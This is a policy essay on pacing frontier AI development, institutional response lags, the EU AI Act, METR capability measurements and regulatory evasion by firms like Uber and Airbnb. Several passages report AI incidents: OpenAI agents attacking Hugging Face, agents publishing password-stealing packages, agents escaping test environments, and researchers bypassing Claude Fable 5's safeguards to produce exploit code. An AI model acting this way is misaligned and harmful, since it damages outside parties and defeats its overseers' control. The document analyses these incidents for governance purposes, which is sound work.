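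However, radical optionality doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the new powers. Well-informed officials may see a danger coming and still lack the votes to act. Radical optionality also does little for safety researchers, who need time to solve technical problems no matter how quickly governments move.

### If China does not slow down

The most common objection to pacing is that rivals abroad would overtake the countries that adopted it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. If Chinese companies kept their present speed, American companies could be delayed by about seven months before they lost the lead, which is less than the minimum of one year that Amodei wants.

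ChinaTalk replies that Chinese companies would not keep their present speed if American companies slowed down, because their progress depends on American progress. They train their models partly on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy proven methods, and buy training materials after prices fall. American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead, but the Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the American lead would shrink more slowly than a simple count of lost months suggests.

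This reply is reasonable, but it gets weaker as Chinese companies catch up, because they would eventually have to make their own discoveries. It also conflicts with another American policy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If the reduction lasts, the American lead should grow and leave more room for a slowdown, but the slowdown would then do less to hold China back.

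Lifland thinks the lead is far too short in any case. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first. China's first response to Amodei's September proposal was hostile. Alberto reports that the newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

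### Who would hold the brake

American companies also have reasons not to slow down for one another. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that a company that waits while its rivals release better models can lose customers, investors and researchers. An agreement to wait together might be illegal. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that American courts could treat it as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection.

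Pacing therefore needs help from the slow institutions it is supposed to protect. Amodei's answer, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, is that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime, because passing laws takes time. A better answer is that one early law limiting the speed of AI development could give legislators time to pass all the later ones. They would still have to pass that first law in time, and to give some agency the power to adjust the limit without new legislation.

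E/acc's founders would ask who controls that agency, and people with no sympathy for e/acc already ask the same question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race leads to bad outcomes but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow everyone down.

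*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article written after Anthropic's shares began trading, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check the new one. It also objects that the 14-day wait exempts safety work and that Anthropic decides what counts. The article accepts that some delay probably happened, since Anthropic had already reported one in a share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

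Embedded evaluators would partly answer this complaint if they could report what they found. The charge of self-interest is also open to doubt, because a waiting period for much more capable models slows the leading company most. It cannot use its best model for research while its rivals catch up. But a company that expects to stay ahead might prefer a predictable delay to harsher regulation.

Any design for the rules gives somebody power. A fixed cap on research computing leaves officials little room for favouritism, but it would also slow harmless work. Officials who judge each model's risk can make finer distinctions, but they could also punish a company for political reasons. Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret. Courts would probably have to enforce that process, which would take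 time.

### Rules made too early

Rules written before anyone understands a technology can be hard to remove. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, Karnofsky (2024) describes a dilemma: premature rules may be badly designed and obstruct progress, but waiting for research on AI's risks to mature could easily take decades.

He suggests that companies develop safety practices the way they develop software, by releasing an imperfect version and revising it often. His example is the if-then commitment, such as a developer's promise to add certain safeguards if its model can help someone build a dangerous weapon. He thinks critics should focus more on how often a company revises its commitments than on how rigorous the first draft was. Under his proposal, governments would encourage this work and hold off on detailed regulation.

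Revision works best when mistakes are small and show up quickly. A company can correct a flawed safety test next month, but it cannot take back a powerful model after publishing it for anyone to download. Companies can also weaken their commitments when they revise them. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

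The policy writer Dean W. Ball signed the pacing letter. In a remark quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he said that he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today’s rate". Pacing of this kind would limit future acceleration without slowing progress below its present rate, and it would worry an accelerationist less than a permanent regime would. A law would still need an expiry date or some other test for when the danger has passed, because an agency with the power to slow AI might find reasons to keep that power.

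### A government that refuses

Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. The United States could hardly lead an international effort without the president's support, and his refusal made new limits at home much less likely.

But this was a choice, and Trump made it quickly. The American government had time to consider pacing AI and its president decided against it, so a longer interval between models would not have changed the answer. This is a problem for anyone who expects pacing by itself to lead to better decisions, and for Land, who would have to count a prompt refusal to intervene as paralysis.

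Leicht thinks both Congress and the executive branch could soon become willing to constrain AI, even without a deal with China, as dangerous incidents continue and the speed of progress begins to frighten people. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is fairly pessimistic about restraint even within one country, but also argues that political will might change dramatically as AI transforms the world. If political will does change, tools built now would be useful to a later government, even though the present one does not want them.

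### Change the speed or change the institutions

Supporters of pacing and supporters of e/acc agree that institutions are slow but disagree about how to respond. Verdon would rely on markets and let AI develop as fast as it can. Amodei would slow AI so that safety researchers and elected governments have time to do their work. Winter and Bullock agree with Verdon that governments should avoid burdening AI companies now, but want to strengthen existing institutions.

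The choice between slowing AI and speeding up institutions depends largely on whether AI progress keeps accelerating. If capability keeps doubling every six months, a government that cuts its response time from two years to six months will see capability double only once before a rule takes effect, instead of four times. If AI research automates itself and the doubling time falls to six weeks, capability will again double about four times before the rule takes effect, and the government will be as far behind as it was before the reform.

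## How fast institutions respond

The first premise of the strategic argument is that AI capability grows faster than institutions respond to it. People on every side accept this, but they seldom ask how large the gap is. It varies by institution. In June 2026 the American government restricted a new AI model three days after its release. European officials waited more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release for the power to enforce rules on models like it.

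### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the gap between new technologies and the law the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that technology was speeding up while legal oversight was "if anything, slowing down". He found reasons for this in every branch of American government. Congress takes up only a few issues each session and may not return to one for decades. Agencies have to do more and more analysis for a new rule to survive a court challenge, a problem scholars call ossification. Judges follow precedent, and a case can take years to reach a final appeal.

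He gives two examples of institutions responding slowly. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon came to think that at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer at very high doses, but Congress did not fix the law until 1996. In 2001 the appeal judges in the Microsoft monopoly case had to rule on conduct from six years earlier, a gap they said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

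Another of his examples has little to do with slowness. In 1990 Congress based penalties for states on how far they exceeded an ozone limit of 0.12 parts per million, although the same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the penalty scale no longer made sense. Congress could have avoided this by writing "the current limit" instead of a number, no matter how long it took to pass the law.

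Marchant measures technology with doubling times for transistors, DNA sequences and internet hosts, but for institutions he relies mainly on anecdotes and on experts who complain that the law is behind. He admits that scholars disagree about how serious ossification is, and that slow law sometimes helps because it gives people stability and keeps officials from locking in a bad technical choice. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could slow down valuable technologies, so he proposes only legal remedies, such as expiry dates for laws, compulsory reviews and specialised courts.

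*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) connects the pacing problem with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, governments can still change its course but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, it is entrenched and hard to change. The evasion version of the strategic argument is a plan to reach the entrenched stage before anyone acts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that in a field like AI, the problem may have changed by the time a rule arrives, so even a well-drafted rule may no longer address it.

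### What a year of delay costs

If AI capability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during an institutional response lag of L months. With a 12-month lag, that factor is about 3.3 if capability doubles every seven months and 8 if it doubles every four.

| Response lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
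| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times | 256 times |

If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 8 during the 12 months a government takes to respond. Halving the lag takes the square root of that factor, so a government that responds in six months reduces it to about 2.8. Halving the doubling time squares the factor.

The most widely quoted doubling times come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In January, METR (2026) reported doubling times of 197 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The 131-day figure is itself uncertain, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Over a one-year lag, that range implies growth by a factor of between about 5 and about 11.

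The measure that doubles is METR's "time horizon", the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length by paying skilled people to do it and recording how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. The people METR times are new to the task, so they are more like a contractor on the first day than an experienced employee. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's working day, and a doubling of the horizon does not mean that the danger has doubled.

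*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that going from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tasks between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for the models, so a model can move quickly through that range without becoming much more capable. Two doublings of the time horizon may therefore represent very different amounts of progress, depending on where they start.

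By November METR's researchers were struggling to keep up with the models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty of measuring them. METR's update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when a task needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The doubling times are therefore more relevant to a legislator worried about hacking than to one worried about the future of senior managers.

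The doubling time may also be shrinking. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. With a four-month doubling time, doubling the pace raises growth over a one-year lag from a factor of 8 to a factor of 64. The low end of METR's range gives a factor of about 15, and the high end gives 512. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't narrow the range.

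### From proposal to enforcement in Europe

The European Union's AI Act is a useful test case because the EU began work on it early and still fell behind the technology. In *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Tekla Emborg points out that the European Commission's original proposal did not define general-purpose AI. It dealt with systems built for particular uses, such as software that sorts job applications. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which people could use for a wide range of tasks.

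| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that covers general-purpose models | 32 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
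| 2 December 2027 | Most duties for high-risk uses begin | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products begin | 87 |

At a doubling time of seven months, 63 months is nine doublings, or a 512-fold increase. Counting from April 2021 is unfair to the EU, however, because ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. Counting from that release, the duties began after 32 months and the Commission could enforce them after 44.

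METR's measurements give a better idea of how much changed. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, while the European Parliament was still working out its position, and GPT-5 in August 2025, days after the model duties began. In METR's January figures, GPT-4 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes, 61 times as long. On METR's older set of tasks, the figures are 5.4 and 138 minutes, a factor of only 26. The results differ because METR changed the tasks and the testing software, so they don't support an exact figure for how much more capable AI became while the EU deliberated.

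The Act's general duties for developers of the most capable models, which are to assess risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, can still work if AI development speeds up by a large factor. The details that legislators fixed before they understood the technology are more of a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some current rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers. The EU foresaw some of this, and its Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law. Emborg had argued for delegating powers in this way. She accepted that it reduces democratic legitimacy somewhat, but noted that Parliament and the member states can still object to the Commission's changes.

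LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a specific use and never adapted it when they added the rules for models. An incident counts if it leads to death or serious injury, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates fundamental rights or seriously harms property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading a developer whose AI breaks into another company's computers may not have to report it. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches also count, but the guidelines are not binding.

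More than half of the 44-month lag was a choice by legislators. Negotiators needed about 12 months after ChatGPT appeared to agree on rules for models, and finishing the text and bringing it into force took another eight. The remaining 24 months were a waiting period that legislators wrote into the Act so that companies could prepare and the Commission could hire people. A more frightened legislature could have made that period shorter.

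The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, and according to the National Law Review the change entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the old deadline. The EU took more than three years to pass the Act but only about eight months to delay part of it. Its institutions can move quickly when enough of their members agree, as they did here on giving industry more time.

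### Long stillness, then a jolt

The formula treats L as a fixed number, but political scientists have good evidence that governments do not respond at a steady speed. Marchant partly acknowledges this when he says that legislatures often need a crisis to make them act.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave the standard account in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from palaeontologists, who use it for species that barely change for long periods and then change abruptly. They tracked press coverage and congressional hearings on issues such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking over several decades. In the 1950s a small circle of officials, engineers and companies ran American nuclear policy, and press coverage was mostly favourable. Critics later took their case to the courts, state regulators and other committees of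 Congress, coverage turned hostile, and the circle lost control. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of 1978, a few months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

One explanation for why institutions respond late is that politicians can pay attention to only a few issues at a time. They leave the rest to specialists, who mostly like the present arrangements, and warnings build up without effect. Once an issue reaches the top of the agenda, politicians react to all the warnings that have built up.

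If governments ignore news and then overreact, as this theory holds, the yearly changes in what they do should include more tiny changes and more huge ones than a bell curve would. Smooth adjustment to many small pieces of news would produce a bell curve. Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen tested this in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (2003) with 15 sets of American data, including election results, stock prices, stages of the lawmaking process and budgets. Every set had the predicted excess of tiny and huge changes. The pattern was strongest where a decision takes the most effort and agreement, which suggests that the obstacles that slow an institution down also make its changes more abrupt.

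Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) extended the test to other countries in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*. They found that yearly changes in public spending in a number of Western democracies follow a power function, in both presidential and parliamentary systems. Local governments made fewer large, sudden changes than national ones. To see what a power function implies, suppose that one budget item in ten changes by more than 10 percent in a year, and that changes twice as large are a quarter as common. Then one item in 250 changes by more than 50 percent. Under a bell curve with the same share of changes above 10 percent, a change that large would practically never happen.

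Faster AI progress can make institutions respond sooner if they act once harm reaches a certain level. Suppose a parliament ignores AI until the harm reaches 16 times today's level and then needs 12 months to get a rule into force. Suppose also that harm grows in step with capability. If capability doubles every seven months, parliament starts to act after 28 months and the rule takes effect after 40. If capability doubles every four months, parliament starts to act after 16 months and the rule takes effect after 28, a year sooner. The harm is still greater when the rule takes effect, at 128 times today's level compared with 52, but it would have reached 1,024 times if the rule had still taken 40 months.

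Institutions can go a long time without responding, and a company that hopes to outrun them can use that time to grow. But the speed that makes rules obsolete also makes warnings accumulate faster, and when institutions do react, the reaction may be out of proportion to the latest event.

The evidence from budgets measures how large changes are, not how soon they follow a problem. It is also no basis for predicting whether a sudden, large change will come before a particular disaster, or whether the resulting policy will be any good.

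### Responses since 2023

Institutions have a short but varied record of responding to AI. The table below shows how long after an event each response came, and whether the event caused the response.

| Event | Response | Delay | Binding? | Caused by the event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT exposes some users' data, 20 March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, 30 March 2023 | 10 days | Yes | Partly |
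| Release of ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | China's interim rules on generative AI take effect, 15 August 2023 | 8.5 months | Yes | Probably |
| Release of ChatGPT | EU duties for general-purpose models begin, 2 August 2025 | 32 months | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers bypass safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released 9 June 2026 | US export controls, 12 June 2026 | 3 days or less | Yes | Yes, by Anthropic's account |
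| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training, 18 August 2026 | 5 weeks | No | Probably |
| Hugging Face attack | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry, September 2026 | 8 weeks | No new rule | Yes |
| Hugging Face attack | Federal Trade Commission inquiry, confirmed 30 September 2026 | None: it began earlier | No new rule | No, only confirmed later |
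| Hugging Face attack | California's governor orders state agencies to propose changes to its AI law, 2026 | Months | On agencies only | Yes, at least partly |
| Hugging Face attack | White House accord with six technology companies, 29 September 2026 | 11 weeks | No | Later, cause unclear |
| Hugging Face attack | New York's RAISE Act takes effect, 1 January 2027 | 5.5 months | Yes | No, lawmakers had already passed it |

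Italy's data protection authority acted fast because it could apply an existing law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers personal data in general and which the EU adopted in 2016, six years before ChatGPT's release. Besides the data leak, the authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, then added privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The authority let the service return on 28 April.

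China regulated without such a pause. Its internet regulator published draft rules in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final version took effect by mid-August. ChatGPT was never officially available in China, so the regulator was probably responding to the rush of Chinese companies to copy it. The regulator softened the draft before adopting it and called the result "interim", which makes later changes easier. This quick response somewhat supports Lu's claim that China has more tools for managing AI, although few people in democracies would want to copy the political system that made it possible.

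The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is the fastest case. Anthropic released the model on Tuesday 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, it received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive cited national security authorities without giving details of the concern. Because the company could not check users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

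Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the reason for the directive was a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around the model's safeguards that made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic said that weaker models could do the same. It trained a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

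Even if capability doubles every four months, it grows by less than 2 percent in three days, so the government acted much faster than capability grew. Its decision may still have been a poor one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, but if its tests are right, officials took a leading model away from all its users over something that other models on the market could already do. Land predicted that institutions would be too slow to act coherently. In the Fable 5 case, officials seem instead to have acted too hastily, which an accelerationist might find more worrying than a slow regulator.

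In these fast responses, officials in Rome and Washington used broad powers they already held. The EU had to write new rules, which took years. A country therefore has no single response lag, L, because the lag may be days for an existing power and years for a new statute. Calculations based on a single L can understate what a government can do in an emergency. They can also overstate what it has solved if they treat an emergency measure as a substitute for a proper law.

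### What followed the Hugging Face attack

About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, according to LawAI. The attack was about as strong a warning as anyone could expect short of a disaster with casualties. Five months later, none of the responses to it listed in the table above had put a new legal duty on an AI developer.

Companies responded first. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and was rewriting its safety rules. A company can do this in days because it needs nobody else's agreement, but it can undo it just as quickly. OpenAI paused more work in late September, though the Press Trust of India traced that pause to a separate incident on 20 September.

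Several government actions only appeared to be reactions to the attack. Reuters reported the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies at the end of September, but according to Axios it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. New York's legislators had also finished work on the RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI models, before July. In the White House accord, six companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, with no legal penalty for breaking the agreement. The accord came after a summer of incidents and lobbying, and nobody can say how much the attack contributed to it.

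In Executive Order N-9-26, California's governor asked for a new definition of the incidents that AI developers must report, so that it covers cases like the Hugging Face attack. The state already had a reporting law, SB 53, passed in 2025. But LawAI found that three of the law's four incident categories apply only after physical harm has occurred, so an AI agent that escapes its test environment and attacks another company will often not count. California had acted before the attack but had targeted the wrong kinds of incident, which illustrates the early half of Collingridge's dilemma. LawAI wants the state's emergency office to be able to add categories by regulation, which would shorten the delay when another unforeseen kind of incident occurs.

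The EU's reporting rules worked slightly better. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack, although it is arguable whether the Act required it to. The company did not report an earlier incident in May, in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords. A regulator cannot respond to a problem until it learns of it, so a company can delay the response by not reporting.

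The table is seriously flawed as evidence because it lists only events that got a response. It omits harms that institutions missed or chose to ignore, for which the delay is still growing. A fair test would start with a complete list of harms. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with AI in robots and other machines, suggests measuring separately how long authorities take to learn of a change, how long they take to respond, and how long help takes to reach the people it harms. Nobody seems to have collected such figures for AI in general. Without them, the claim that institutions always respond too late is about as well supported as the claim that they usually cope.

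### Does capability set the pace at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton when they wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think the speed of institutions should be compared with how fast AI use spreads, rather than with AI capability, as this section has done so far. A model that can do something in a laboratory changes nothing for a court, a union or a hospital regulator until somebody turns it into a product, people use it, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this process takes decades for a technology as general as AI, however models score on tests.

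Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came roughly forty years after the first power stations, when owners rebuilt factories around many small motors, changed the layouts and retrained workers. New technology spreads even more slowly where mistakes can kill, because hospitals, insurers and regulators demand evidence. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, premise 1 has the relationship partly backwards, because institutions' caution helps determine how fast AI arrives.

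The adoption figures partly support them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that rate, the share would take more than two years to double. McKinsey reported the same month that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profits had stayed at 37 percent.

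Under the lag formula, if the problem a legislature faces grows with the number of firms using AI, it becomes about 1.8 times as large during a two-year lag. If it grows with capability that doubles every four months, it becomes 64 times as large. The comparison is rough, because a firm that uses AI for everything counts the same as one that tries it for a newsletter. But it shows that much of the alarm about institutional speed depends on whether one measures adoption or capability.

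Even for programmers, who face few of these barriers, there is a gap between what AI produces and what reaches users. In September 2026, MIT Sloan described research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang that found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Using figures from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research work than METR's tests suggest. He adds that the length of tasks AI completes 80 percent of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had extrapolated. But a few months of data from one company is weak evidence for a trend, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest the opposite. Naam notes that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

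People who argue that adoption is faster often cite ChatGPT, which by Emborg's count reached 100 million users in two months, while Instagram took two and a half years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply convincingly that opening a free website is not the kind of change that takes decades, and that the number of people who have tried a tool is weak evidence of how much of their work they do with it.

Harms that don't depend on wide adoption are a harder case. The Hugging Face attack mostly involved an internal model that OpenAI says it never meant to release. No customer had adopted the model and no company had reorganised around it, but it was capable enough to do damage outside OpenAI. A single criminal group with a good model could do something similar, and a company that uses AI to speed up its own research can advance the frontier without anyone outside using the result.

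Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that damage depends on defences as well as attacks, and that defenders can use AI too. They are right that defences matter, but defences also take time to spread. If a new model can find a certain kind of flaw, a single attacker using it can hurt somebody, while thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies have to adopt the repair before everyone is safe. The slower diffusion is, the longer that takes. Their argument is therefore reassuring mainly for institutions that deal with jobs, professional licences and consumer products, which probably have years to adapt. An agency responsible for computer security has to act faster, and it cannot wait until a change shows up in the adoption figures.

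## Whether moving first defeats regulation or provokes it

A late response is still possible unless the institution has lost the power to act. In the evasion version of the strategic argument, it loses that power because the technology has become too popular or useful for lawmakers to restrict. Start-ups were trying to achieve this years before e/acc existed, and some succeeded.

### Growing too big to ban

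Some companies plan from the beginning to change the laws that stand in their way. Barry and Pollman (2016) call this practice "regulatory entrepreneurship" and describe how it usually works. The company starts in a legal grey area, where it can claim that lawmakers never had its kind of business in mind. It grows as fast as it can, often at a loss. When regulators object, it asks its customers to complain to them, then bargains over a new law.

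After Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its riders the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds wrote to him within days. It also hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone.

Yishan Wong, an investor and former chief executive of Reddit, applied the evasion argument to Airbnb. He expected that hotels would take time to react and officials would take longer to debate, pass and enforce a rule, and that by then Airbnb would be an established global business with most voters on its side. Marc Andreessen, who later adopted the e/acc label, passed on similar advice about bitcoin in 2013. One of his lawyers had told him that regulators would fight over who got to regulate it, and that the investors' job was "to sneak through the fight".

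The strategy depends on whether a service can gain enough users before institutions respond. Suppose a service starts with 2,000 users in a city of a million people and doubles every three months, and the council will not ban anything that more than 100,000 people use. The service is safe from a ban after about 17 months. A council that needs two years to write a new rule will be too late, but a court that can apply an existing rule within five months will face a company with only about 6,300 users.

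Barry and Pollman think the plan works best when a business can add users quickly, without slow and expensive investment, and is in frequent contact with them, so that it can mobilise them. It helps to have both rich users, because American politicians respond more to them, and poorer users with sympathetic stories. They also think it works better when the penalty is a fine rather than prison, and when elected city or state officials make the decision, because judges care less about petitions and national politics costs far more to influence.

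Even a very popular product may not survive if a federal court decides its fate under national law. Napster, which let people swap music files, had plenty of enthusiastic users but went bankrupt because it was fighting national copyright law in federal court. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, also went bankrupt after losing a copyright case in the Supreme Court. Some products do survive, such as video recorders, whose makers won their copyright case.

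### One company in three countries

Uber took much the same approach everywhere, which makes it a good case for comparing institutions. Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, used interviews and 631 newspaper articles to study its arrival in the United States, Germany and Sweden. The United States and Germany had both regulated taxis heavily, so the strictness of the old rules cannot explain why Uber did so much better in the United States than in Germany.

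American cities and states decided separately whether to allow Uber, so it could start wherever it was welcome and use its success there to put pressure on neighbouring places. It presented itself as defending choice against a taxi monopoly, and politicians of both parties were afraid of looking hostile to technology. The price of a New York taxi licence fell from about $1.3 million in 2014 to about $250,000 two years later.

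In Germany, Uber began offering cheap rides with unlicensed drivers in April 2014. The taxi companies had national associations and went straight to court. By September they had a nationwide injunction, and a ruling in Frankfurt the following March effectively ended the service. Uber never recruited enough drivers to keep waits short, so it had no large group of loyal customers to mobilise. Judges treated the dispute as a question of licensing law, and the taxi companies won support from politicians on the left and right by defending the rule of law.

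Sweden had already deregulated taxis, so Uber established itself more easily there. The main dispute was about tax. Taxi firms, unions and tax authorities argued that the welfare state depended on everyone paying their share, which appealed to Swedes as taxpayers rather than passengers. Sweden ended Uber's use of unlicensed drivers but adapted its rules so that Uber could continue with licensed ones.

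According to STIAS's *Regulating Uber* (2019), Thelen later told an audience in South Africa that countries "have to act quickly or mobilise consumers to the cause", since no politician wants to take away a service people love. This supports the evasion argument, but only where institutions are slow. Germany got its first nationwide order in only five months, without needing a new law.

Uber's American victories were also less permanent than they looked. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting its growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed riders a 25-minute wait, and the city received more than 20,000 emails in five days. De Blasio dropped the plan. Three years later, without banning Uber, the city stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars.

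### Short-term rentals and late enforcement

Airbnb won a similar fight in San Francisco in 2015, when voters rejected stricter limits on short-term rentals. Barry and Pollman report that the company spent $8.4 million and that its volunteers knocked on 285,000 doors.

Airbnb eventually lost in New York City. In 2010 the state banned most rentals of whole apartments for less than 30 days, but the city had to pursue hosts one at a time, and Airbnb kept growing there for more than a decade. In September 2023 the city began enforcing a law that required hosts to register and barred booking platforms from processing payments for unregistered hosts. Most short-term listings soon disappeared. Airbnb was by then a public company with millions of users, so size alone did not protect it.

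The new law worked because a few platforms handled the payments for thousands of hosts. Airbnb's growth had made it easier to regulate. In New York, Airbnb also faced opposition from tenants who blamed it for high rents and a hotel workers' union that wanted it gone. People in both groups could vote against it whether or not they used the service.

### Which conditions AI shares

AI resembles ride-hailing in some of the ways that matter to regulators, but not in others.

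| Condition | Uber in American cities | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quick to expand | Yes, in drivers' own cars | Software yes, data centres no |
| In touch with users | Through the app | Through the chatbot |
| Popular | With rich and poor riders | Widely used but widely distrusted |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly taxi owners and drivers | Workers, people near data centres, victims of hacking |
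| Penalties | Mostly fines | Mostly fines so far |
| Who decides | Cities and states | States, national governments, the EU and courts |

Low penalties favor AI companies. California's law on advanced models, for example, caps fines at $1 million per violation, which a company with billions in revenue can easily afford. Money also helps them survive lawsuits. Copyright lawsuits shut down Napster, but in 2025 Anthropic could settle authors' claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

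AI developers benefit less than Uber did from having many possible regulators. One friendly city gave Uber a base for pressuring others. An AI developer sells the same model everywhere, so one strict state with a large market can influence what the developer does in all fifty. This is probably why technology companies, which once benefited from varied local rules, now want Congress to replace them with a single national standard.

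A bigger weakness in the evasion plan is that users protect only what they already use. Hundreds of millions of people would notice if a government tried to switch off today's chatbots, but nobody would lose anything they had if it delayed the next model by a year. Evasion could therefore make existing AI almost impossible to ban and still leave governments free to slow the development of frontier models, which is what accelerationists care about most.

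### What happened to nuclear power

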